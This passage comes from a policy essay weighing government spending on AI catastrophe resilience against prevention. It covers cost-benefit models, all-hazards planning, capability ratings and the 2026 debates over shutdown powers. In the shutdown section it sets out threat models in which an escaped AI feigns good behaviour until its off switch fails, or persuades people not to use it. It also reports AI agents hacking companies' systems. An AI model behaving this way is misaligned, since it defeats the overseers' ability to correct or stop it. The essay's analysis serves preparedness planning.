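Jones's spending shares are also hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life he starts from. In his central case, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of about $136,000 each, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 to each person, about a quarter of what they spend.

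The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but consumption in his model covers a ten-year period. Putting both in ten-year units makes the value of life a tenth as large and reduces the best budget in the central case to zero. It also raises the threshold below which spending nothing is best from 1 in 420 to about 1 in 42. His August 2025 slides use the same set-up.

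This doesn't refute the case for spending, because the best budget depends heavily on the inputs. With the correction and a 5% risk, the model gives 8.3% of GDP. The simple calculation also still holds. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,600 a person, so it pays for itself if it cuts the risk of everyone's death by 0.086 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.914%. In Jones's central case, that money would cut the risk by only 0.033 points. Anyone defending spending of 1% of GDP has to argue either that the risk is higher than he assumes or that the money would reduce it more.

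On the last of those slides, Jones says a smaller sum, a third of 1% of GDP or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. That is roughly $300 a person, which would be worth spending if it cut the risk by about 3 in 100,000.

### Present lives are enough

Many people who worry about extinction are longtermists, who give great importance to making the far future go well. Some argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because vast numbers of future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that a democratic government can't use that argument, because many voters reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk. The paper also argues that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending.

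They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% a decade. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American's chance of dying this way in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

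Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US transport department's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays the full cost at the start, gets all the benefit ten years later, and discounts at 7%, the highest official rate, they find that the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

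With less cautious inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But the result depends on the 0.1-point figure, which has little support. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. If the true figure were one in two thousand, the package would fail their cautious test, because the benefit would be $323 billion, less than the cost.

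Up to $10 billion of the package would go to AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would pay for defences against disease, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The network alone would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

Their best evidence concerns these disease measures, and it doesn't rely on any estimate of an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad has come about once a century, which implies a chance of about 1% each year. Cutting that chance by a fifth, to 0.8%, is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the disease measures to cost. A health ministry could accept this calculation even if it considered AI takeover science fiction.

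### When the tail decides the answer

The argument so far supports spending only if the benefits cover the cost on average. A stronger version of the insurance view holds that averages stop being a reliable guide when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the mathematical case for this view in his work on climate change.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the fact that we have observed too few disasters to learn how widely outcomes are spread. Suppose losses follow a bell curve and we're sure that its standard deviation is 1. The chance of a loss bigger than 5 is then about 1 in 3.5 million. Now suppose there's a 10% chance that the standard deviation is 3 instead. The chance of a loss bigger than 5 rises to about 1 in 210, nearly all of it from the possibility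 that we've misjudged the spread. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

He combines this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In the usual formula, the value of that dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, then as outcomes worsen, their probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, and the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. This is Weitzman's "dismal theorem". A cost-benefit analysis then has no finite answer unless someone caps the loss by choosing a value for civilisation as a whole, and that choice strongly affects the result.

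Weitzman argues that, other things being equal, the vaguer the estimate of an extreme event, the more weight anyone who dislikes risk should give it. Officials often do the opposite and set aside a tiny probability because the evidence for it is poor. If Weitzman is right, an official who calls loss of control unproven should see that uncertainty as a reason to worry about it more.

His fellow economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. As Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows in a simplified version, everything depends on two numbers. Let α measure how strongly people dislike risk, and let the probability of consumption near some very low level c shrink in proportion to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected satisfaction is finite only if

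k + 2 > α

It is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, so ordinary analysis works, but it is infinite when α is 3.5 and k is 1. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to make it infinite.

Nordhaus also thinks the assumption about ruin is unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, even one in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like that. The theorem no longer holds if the worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

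His other objection matters more for a budget. Weitzman's theorem describes how bad things might be but includes no policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the chance of one hitting is no reason to buy anything. A ministry should apply the same test to AI. An outcome in which nobody could restore control and no stockpile or backup would help may be the most frightening, but it doesn't make a stockpile more valuable.

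Nordhaus offers a practical test of whether extreme events should drive a decision. An engineer setting a rule for building near a fault might first consider only earthquakes that come at least once a century, then add the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. She can ignore rarer events if the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, but not if it keeps growing. An official could add up expected losses from AI in the same way. If events ten times as damaging are a hundred times rarer, the total soon settles, but if they are only ten times rarer, each step adds the same amount and the total depends on where the official stops.

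Nordhaus concluded from the history of economic disasters that the tail didn't seem fat enough for the theorem to apply, though he accepted that extreme events can matter enormously. His conclusion is reassuring about wars and depressions, but less so about a technology with no such history. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Those ideas are still a good reason not to treat a poorly understood catastrophe as if its probability were zero, but they don't establish how much to spend.

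### Several catastrophes at once

Advocates of protection against asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war and extreme climate change can all make the same case for insurance. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, two economists whose work Jones cites, proved in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that when the catastrophes are large, preventing all of them may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one alone would be. In that case, a government would be mistaken to test each proposal separately and fund every one that passes.

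Suppose a country faces five separate catastrophes, and preventing each one costs 14% of its remaining consumption for ever. Before these costs, the country's welfare starts at 1 and rises by 0.2 for each catastrophe it prevents.

| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare before costs | Share of consumption left | Welfare after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 86.0% | 1.03 |
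| 2 | 1.4 | 74.0% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 63.6% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 54.7% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 47.0% | 0.94 |

Preventing any one of the five passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the country does best by preventing two, and preventing all five leaves it worse off than preventing none. Each prevention costs 14%, and making up for that loss takes a gain of just over 16%. The first prevention adds 0.2 to 1, a gain of 20%, while the third adds 0.2 to 1.4, a gain of only 14%, which is too small to cover its cost.

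This is a serious problem for budgets as large as Jones's central case, since a country that spent 15.8% of GDP on the threat from AI could hardly spend as much on each of four other threats. It barely affects a $3.4 billion programme, which costs about 0.01% of GDP. At that size, a government can test proposals one at a time with little error.

Measures against the same threat also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine that a catastrophic engineered pandemic requires both an initial release and a failure to contain it, each with a 10% chance, so the combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and the wastewater network would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk. Whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the danger. A ministry that adds up the separately estimated reductions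 from ten such programmes will greatly overestimate how much safer they make it.

### Whose probability, and what a dollar buys

Critics of the insurance view say that its probabilities are invented. Jones can point to a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, well above his central figure of 1%. But the survey is weak evidence. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at the same conference, listed several biases that might affect the answers, including overconfidence and question framing. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording changed the researchers' answers implausibly.

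Supporters reply that the probability only has to exceed the break-even level. It is much easier to argue that it does when that level is 1 in 100,000 a year than when it is 1 in 100.

Without an agreed probability, a government can consider every estimate that seems reasonable and choose the action that does best under the worst of them. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, suggests it as an alternative to Jones's method. (The title slide is dated 2023, though the paper is from 2025.) If experts' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, an official following this rule acts as if the probability were 1 in 100. This comes closest to what the homeowner does. It also gives great power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable, since adding one more pessimistic estimate can raise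 the budget tenfold.

Uncertainty about what the money achieves may weaken the case more. Jones uses 0.01 for the effectiveness of spending, but Lashkari's slide has two question marks instead. Lashkari points out that the deaths from Covid-19 and the costs of preventing them were both fairly clear, whereas it isn't clear what an investment against AI catastrophe would consist of. Jones's own slides list the effectiveness of spending as the incomplete part of his argument.

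Even supporters disagree widely about how much the spending would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley think $400 billion would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, counting nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. In Jones's central case, the same money would reduce it by about 0.0045 points, roughly a twelfth as much. Neither estimate comes from a measured result.

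Lashkari also doubts that a government can protect people from AI without slowing its development. Most of the proposals he looked at would slow AI down, and the delay in its benefits should be counted against them. Jones leaves out this delay, since income in his model is the same however much people spend on safety. The economist Joshua Gans goes further, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he were right, a government would find little worth funding with a large appropriation.

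He probably overstates it, at least for misuse. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring would work against a pathogen designed with AI's help, and governments know how to buy both. His point is harder to answer for loss of control. In that case, a ministry has good reason to spend modestly on finding out what works before committing to anything large. It could pay for exercises, trials and engineering studies, and stop if they showed nothing useful.

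### Any kind of risk reduction

Jones estimates how much it is worth paying to lower the chance of extinction, and in his model it doesn't matter how people do so. The money could fund research into making AI systems safe, slower development, or stockpiles, so his result doesn't favor resilience over prevention. His own list of possible strategies includes no resilience measures. He mentions slowing down, investing in safety research, concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medicine, and taxing the chips that AI runs on.

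Resilience counts in his model only if it lets some people survive an event that would otherwise have killed everyone. A vaccine reserve might do that. Engineers who can run the power grid by hand would save lives and money in a lesser emergency, but an official who wants to fund them has to use the ordinary expected loss from blackouts and can't use the $3.4 billion figure.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can even count against the resilience measures that aim most directly at the worst outcome. One such measure is the refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild. Shulman and Thornley point out that refuges would save only a tiny share of the people alive today, so a calculation based on present lives would justify little spending on them. They propose asking what citizens would pay for humanity's survival as a moral cause. If Americans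 were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

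## The case for capacities that serve many kinds of emergency

A standby generator keeps a hospital running whether a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI system cut off its power. The ministry that buys the generator doesn't have to know which is most likely. Supporters of all-hazards planning would choose most AI resilience measures this way.

Suppose a set of backup generators for hospitals breaks even if the hospitals lose power once in 50 years, and storms alone cause an outage once in 30 years. The generators are then worth buying even if AI never causes a blackout. An official who puts the yearly chance of an AI blackout at 1 in 100 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 100,000 can both approve the purchase. They still need to estimate the chance of a blackout from any cause, but for storms they have decades of records.

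The two officials agree only because storms alone cut the power often enough to justify the cost of the generators. If storms cut the power only once in 80 years, the first official would still buy the generators and the second would not.

### From civil defence to all hazards

The idea grew out of American civil defence. Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950 to prepare the country for a Soviet attack, but the emergencies that local civil defence officials actually faced were ones like floods and tornadoes. They wanted to use the programme's sirens, radios and shelters for these too, and the federal government increasingly let them in the 1970s. Meanwhile, state governors complained that they had to deal with a different federal agency for each kind of disaster. President Carter merged many of these agencies into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979, and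 FEMA made all-hazards planning its official approach in the 1980s.

FEMA's planners reasoned that every disaster requires much of the same work, such as warning people, moving them, sheltering them and keeping the radios working. A county could therefore write one plan for those jobs and add short appendices for the needs specific to a flood or a chemical leak.

The appendix for AI may have to be long. Jackson points out that a blackout caused by an AI system could look like one caused by a thunderstorm, but clearing trees off the lines wouldn't end it. Responders might have to find and stop the system that was destabilising the grid, then clean up the power company's corrupted records. The generators and shelters would help in either case, but few emergency managers have practised those other tasks.

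### Choosing without a forecast

Robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in 2003, gives this approach a more formal basis. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, often thousands of computer simulations, rather than starting by asking which future is most likely. They look for an option that does tolerably well in most of those futures, search for the conditions in which it fails, amend it and test it again. Mengesha and colleagues, who want governments to plan for AI on these principles, note that American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already use methods of this kind.

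One common measure is regret, the difference between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best available option would have achieved. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of three programmes, which would avert these amounts of harm, in billions of dollars:

| Programme | Influenza pandemic | Pandemic of another disease | Cyberattack on the grid | AI system out of control | Largest regret |
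|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs for influenza | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| General response staff and communications | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Equipment to contain an AI system | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 12 |

A ministry that wants to avert at least $5 billion in losses in as many futures as possible should fund the general staff, who do so in three of the four futures. If it wants to keep its largest possible regret small, it should buy the containment equipment. Both rules can fairly be called robust, and neither uses probabilities.

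But the second choice depends on the $20 billion in the last row, and nobody has measured anything like it. If the equipment averted only $10 billion, the general staff would be the better choice under both rules.

### What planning for influenza cost

Britain's preparation for pandemics before 2020 is the standard example of the risk of planning around one scenario. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 with influenza in mind. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

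The strategy largely assumed that the disease would spread, so it dealt with treating the sick and coping with the dead and gave little thought to stopping transmission. As a result, nobody had built a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly. Planners also hadn't allowed for spread by people without symptoms, which Mengesha and colleagues call a defining feature of Covid-19. Ministers more or less abandoned the strategy when the pandemic arrived.

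The Inquiry counted more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in the UK by the end of 2023, and judged that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost. It didn't say how much, and it's hard to see how anyone could. So the British experience is good evidence that planning around influenza did damage, but it provides no figure for a business case.

South Korea, like Britain, had prepared with one disease in mind, but it controlled Covid-19 much better in the first months. It had expanded its capacity for testing and contact tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Laboratories and contact tracers are useful against many infections, and South Korea was also lucky that Covid-19 resembled MERS. A ministry can perhaps start from a single scenario safely enough if it asks what else each purchase would be useful for.

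According to the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report on *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, the British government had based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza, but its planners have since begun to consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

### Rating capabilities instead of threats

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to plan for AI emergencies in this way. They wrote a library of scenarios, listed the capabilities a government might need, and rated each one against each scenario.

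They chose four classes of emergency: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Within each class they varied three features, each with two possible values, which gave eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether a few organisations or many had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI systems had begun to improve themselves. They looked for a scenario to fit each combination and, if several fitted, took the most severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 (or 29, by another count in the same paper).

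The purpose was to declare the selection rule in advance, because the choice of scenarios implicitly determines what a government buys. For example, twelve of FEMA's 15 National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s were about terrorism, and the capabilities that officials derived from them were skewed toward terrorism as well.

A capability in this scheme is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. The team listed 65. To rate one, they imagine the emergency unfolding and find the earliest moment when the need exists, when a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and when the action could reach its target. Then they ask three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

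- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?

The gates are followed by two scores, each from 1 to 3. The effectiveness score ranges from making no visible difference to changing the course of the crisis. The side-effects score ranges from requiring only money and effort to causing harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk.

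Suppose an unreleased AI model has copied itself onto rented cloud servers. Cutting off those servers might score 3 for effectiveness and 3 for side effects, if hospitals also rented space on them. A single combined score would hide the conflict between the two.

A government can't use the ratings to decide what to buy until it picks a decision rule. The paper applies five rules and calculates, for each capability, the share of scenarios that satisfy each rule.

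| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability … |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human survival |

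Coordination ranked highest under nearly every rule. The two leading capabilities were institutional mobilisation (roughly, getting the right public bodies to act) and joint action with other countries. If that result holds, a government could start work before deciding how much risk to accept.

The team also judged that a competent government would usually need to prepare all but one of the rated capabilities in advance, rather than improvise them. The shortfall was greatest for loss of control, at 62%, against 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could do some of the work. These ratings are a problem for the simplest version of all-hazards planning, which relies on general systems to handle any emergency, because they suggest such systems would cope worst with loss of control, the emergency least like the others.

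### How much thirteen ratings can show

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Four of the paper's five authors did the rating, and they had also built the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration of the method.

The agreement between the rules is also less impressive than it sounds, because four of the five count a capability if it helps "at least partly" and so are bound to favour similar things. Do-no-harm is a stricter version of no-regret, and worst-case is load-bearing applied to fewer scenarios. Decisive-only is the only rule that uses a different standard of effectiveness and the only one that overturns the ranking.

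How broad a capacity appears also depends partly on how it is worded. "Getting the right public bodies to act" covers something useful in almost any emergency because it is so general. If the team had split it into ten specific tasks, each would have applied to fewer scenarios and ranked lower.

The method counts every scenario equally, which keeps probabilities out of the calculation but gives far-fetched scenarios as much weight as likely ones. A capability that helps in 20 far-fetched scenarios therefore ranks above one that helps only in the scenario everybody expects. The paper concedes that leaving out weights is itself a choice, because the mix of scenarios in the library then determines the weighting. A finance official could fairly object that the method still relies on a forecast, made implicitly by whoever chose the scenarios.

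Nor does the method produce a budget. It yields an order of priority, with no prices and no rule for when to stop buying.

### The National Capabilities Assessment

Britain already tests its capabilities in a similar way. The Cabinet Office periodically examines how well departments could respond to an emergency, through an internal exercise called the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science "red-teamed" the assessment, looking for flaws in the official judgements. The Cabinet Office says it is now acting on the systemic findings, but it hasn't published them.

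The UK government's public account of the assessment doesn't mention AI, but the same document discusses AI under longer-term challenges, alongside jobs, deepfakes and social trust. This fits the government's view of AI as a chronic risk. In its original action plan of July 2025, the government said it generally responds to chronic risks by changing policy and strategy rather than by mounting an emergency response.

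The assessment also depends more on forecasts than its name suggests. Officials measure the 23 capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios in the national planning assumptions, so they have nothing to measure against for an emergency without such a scenario. The assessment presumably covers some AI emergencies as cyberattacks, since officials added attacks on data infrastructure, water supplies and police systems to the risk register in July 2026, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports. But the register has no equivalent entry for an AI system that escapes its operators.

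The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted an independent statutory body to judge the UK's preparedness. The government declined, saying ministers must stay responsible for their own plans, and promised panels of outside experts instead.

Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only route the UK currently has to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. They found no body responsible for working out what capabilities the departments would collectively need. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that a new Cabinet committee would oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The committee may fill that gap, but it would still have to decide who is on call to respond to an emergency at any hour.

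### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson presents resilience as a way for a country to get ahead, as well as a form of protection. Governments talk about AI as a race to build the most advanced systems, he observes, but the winner's benefits arrive over many years, and so does the harm from accidents. The total benefit after subtracting that harm matters most. A country that handles accidents slightly better could therefore overtake one that built the systems first.

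Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower. In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits worth $100 billion a year, and the runner-up starts five years late.

| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | After 405 years |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | $14.5 billion | After 16 years |
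| $102 billion | −$2 billion | $3.1 billion | As soon as it starts |

So the argument is strong if accidents cancel out nearly all of AI's benefits and weak otherwise. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the milder futures. His example also leaves out the cost of resilience. In the middle row, a cost of $4.5 billion a year would cancel the whole advantage.

Even so, his case could persuade a finance ministry that has no interest in catastrophes. It depends only on frequent, moderately expensive accidents, which AI has already begun to cause. He adds that most resilience measures work before anyone knows who or what caused the trouble, whereas sanctions or a military response have to wait until the cause is established. A water company can switch to manual control while investigators are still debating whether a foreign government or a stray AI agent was responsible.

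Jackson leaves out the most extreme scenarios, such as human extinction, so his reasons for spending don't apply to equipment useful only in those scenarios.

### Equipment for the worst case only

Critics say all-hazards planning characteristically undervalues measures that matter in only one kind of emergency. If a government ranks purchases by how many emergencies they would help in, these measures will come near the bottom, even if that one emergency is the worst. For example, a legal power to switch off a dangerous data centre would be no use in a flood. Britain doesn't have this power, as the MP Sobel complained in *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026).

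The pilot gives the critics some support. When Mengesha and colleagues switched from the no-regret rule to the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation fell from the top of the list to one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing an AI system's deployment rose to first place with nine (32%). Institutional coordination helped a little in nearly every scenario but rarely decided the outcome.

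One possible reply is to buy the general capacities first and add a few specialised ones. The pilot suggests that the second list could be short. When the team looked for capabilities that only the survival-threatening scenarios called for, they found one family with four members, which would contain AI models, their deployment, the computing power they run on and the surrounding infrastructure. (Only seven scenarios threatened human survival, so containing deployment must have been decisive in some others too. It may be less of a specialist tool than that finding implies.)

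The reply is weaker for loss of control. The raters judged that some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and that the response would fail if any of the 12 were missing. If they were right, a government that bought capabilities one at a time, starting with the most widely useful, and stopped at eleven would have spent a great deal and still have no working response to that emergency, though the eleven would be useful in others.

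The no-regret rule offers little help with expensive measures. The first steps the paper recommends are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check the government's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both cost so little that even an official who thinks an AI emergency very unlikely could approve them. The hard decisions are about containment equipment and trained staff, which cost much more, take time to prepare and might never be needed. For those, the ministry still has to argue about probability or insurance.

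A team that can respond to many kinds of emergency can still attend only one at a time. A House of Lords committee found after a nine-month inquiry that Britain's crisis plans were largely outdated and couldn't cope with several emergencies at once, according to El Balad's *تقرير برلماني بريطاني يحذر*. The committee called for reserve stocks of essential goods, noting that China supplies 80% of the active ingredient in Britain's penicillin-type antibiotics. An antibiotic reserve would help in a trade war, a natural outbreak or some biological attacks, but if two of these happened at once, a reserve sized for only one would run short.

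### Following the news

General funds are also easy to redirect. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. In July 2005, Congress's auditors found that nearly three-quarters of the department's funding for local police, firefighters and other first responders went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans the next month. Many critics blamed the preoccupation with terrorism for FEMA's poor response, though the agency had other problems too.

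The same audit contains a good argument for all-hazards planning. Of the 36 capabilities on the department's list, 30 were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorist attacks. Spending driven by recent news does less harm if it buys capabilities with several uses.

A threat that has never made the news may get nothing, though. Officials added "digital resilience failure" to the UK's risk register in 2026, drawing on lessons from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. Learning from that outage was sensible, but loss of control over AI has caused no comparable disaster. If officials wait for one before they act, the first may be the emergency they needed to prepare for.

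AI made headlines in autumn 2026 after several AI agents hacked into outside companies' systems. On October 12 the British government said it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

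Governments could limit the drift by planning from a fixed list of scenarios, but such a list becomes outdated. FEMA's 15 scenarios were still shaping American preparations long after the threats had changed, which is why Mengesha and colleagues want officials to revise their scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear. A legislature could also reserve part of the all-hazards budget for equipment that only the rarest emergencies require. To decide how much to reserve, it would need some view of how likely those emergencies are.

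## The case for prevention instead, and the dispute over emergency shutdown

Some people would decline most AI resilience measures even if the money were available. They would rather prevent the emergency, usually by slowing or banning the most dangerous AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to open the next Congress with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in most fields), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A bill she helped introduce in September 2026 would stop training of the largest AI systems until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules.

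People who want prevention can also support protection, just as a town can ban fireworks and still keep a fire engine. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wants both. He proposed a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, and he also planned a bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. People who refuse protection need a further argument: that it wouldn't work, that it would make people careless, or that AI companies ought to provide it. The 2026 disputes among legislators in London and Washington over emergency shutdown are a good test of all three arguments.

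### Whether protection could work at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are the best-known proponents of the view that nobody could manage a superintelligent AI that had escaped control. A system that capable would expect people to try to switch it off. It could behave well until the switch no longer worked, or talk them out of using it.

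They may well be right about superintelligence, but lesser systems can also cause emergencies. Suppose a share f of AI emergencies are beyond any help. The break-even probability then becomes

p* = C / ((1 − f) × e × L)

with C for the yearly cost, L for the loss and e for the share averted in emergencies where the measure can help. The earlier $100 million measure, which averts 10% of a $1 trillion loss, broke even at 1 in 1,000. It breaks even at 1 in 500 if half of the emergencies are hopeless, and at 1 in 100 if nine in ten are. So the futility argument rules out a cheap measure only for someone who thinks nearly every serious AI emergency would be hopeless.

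In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026), a researcher at Wichita State University, also disputes the premise. He thinks there is too little work on what to do after a loss of control because people assume it is unmanageable. He separates emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and accepts that no response plan would help in the impossible ones. But he thinks engineers could prevent some emergencies from being impossible by preparing in advance. He argues that people don't have to outsmart an AI system if it depends on physical things that it can't get around, such as a power station that staff can always shut down by hand.

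Nobody has tested this against a superintelligent system. Gruetzemacher concedes that he doesn't know which organisation could manage such an ambitious programme and that many of the measures might achieve little unless most of the world adopted them.

The futility objection also has a more practical version. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. That is a good reason not to expect a single switch for AI, but a weaker objection to switching off one company's largest model, provided the company hasn't released the weights and knows where its copies are running.

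### Whether protection makes people careless

The second worry is that people who feel protected take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect. Critics of nuclear shelters made a similar complaint during the Cold War.

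No prominent opponent of shutdown powers seems to have raised moral hazard in the 2026 dispute, but some supporters' remarks suggest how it could happen. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that companies are more willing to invest in AI when they understand the safety rules, which he meant as an advantage. But if more hospitals and banks come to depend on a model because it has an off switch, using the switch will do more damage.

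Someone who wants a pause in AI development could also reasonably fear that a shutdown switch would persuade Congress that a pause was unnecessary. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored a shutdown bill, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", as long as people keep the ability to control it.

How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond. If a measure reduces the harm from each accident by 20%, accidents have to become 25% more common before the benefit disappears (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A national grain reserve seems unlikely to make AI companies that much less careful, because they never expected to pay for a famine. A shutdown power might even make a company more careful, because it would lose revenue while its product was off.

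### Whether the companies should do it

One reason the British government's spokesperson gave for rejecting a shutdown power was that companies are responsible for making their products safe and paying for the security that AI needs, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require a kill switch by law, but he too would leave the decision to use it with the developer.

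There are good reasons to make the developer responsible for emergency shutdown. It knows the system best, can probably act fastest, and makes money from the product. But its interests differ from the public's when it has to decide whether to shut the system down. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $100 million in lost revenue and spare the public an expected $500 million of harm. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, shutting down would save it $50 million but lose it $100 million, so it has a financial reason to keep the system running.

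A company's duty to prepare also doesn't show that preparation is unnecessary, only who should pay for it.

### Two amendments at Westminster

Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones both tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced the bill on November 12, 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It would update the security rules for energy, health, transport, water and digital services.

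Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed that ministers could make regulations giving themselves a power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre runs. Before using it, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system;
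- an AI system that a data centre used or deployed had caused this or contributed to it;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report the decision and the reasons to Parliament within seven days. The operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel the order, and the court could award compensation.

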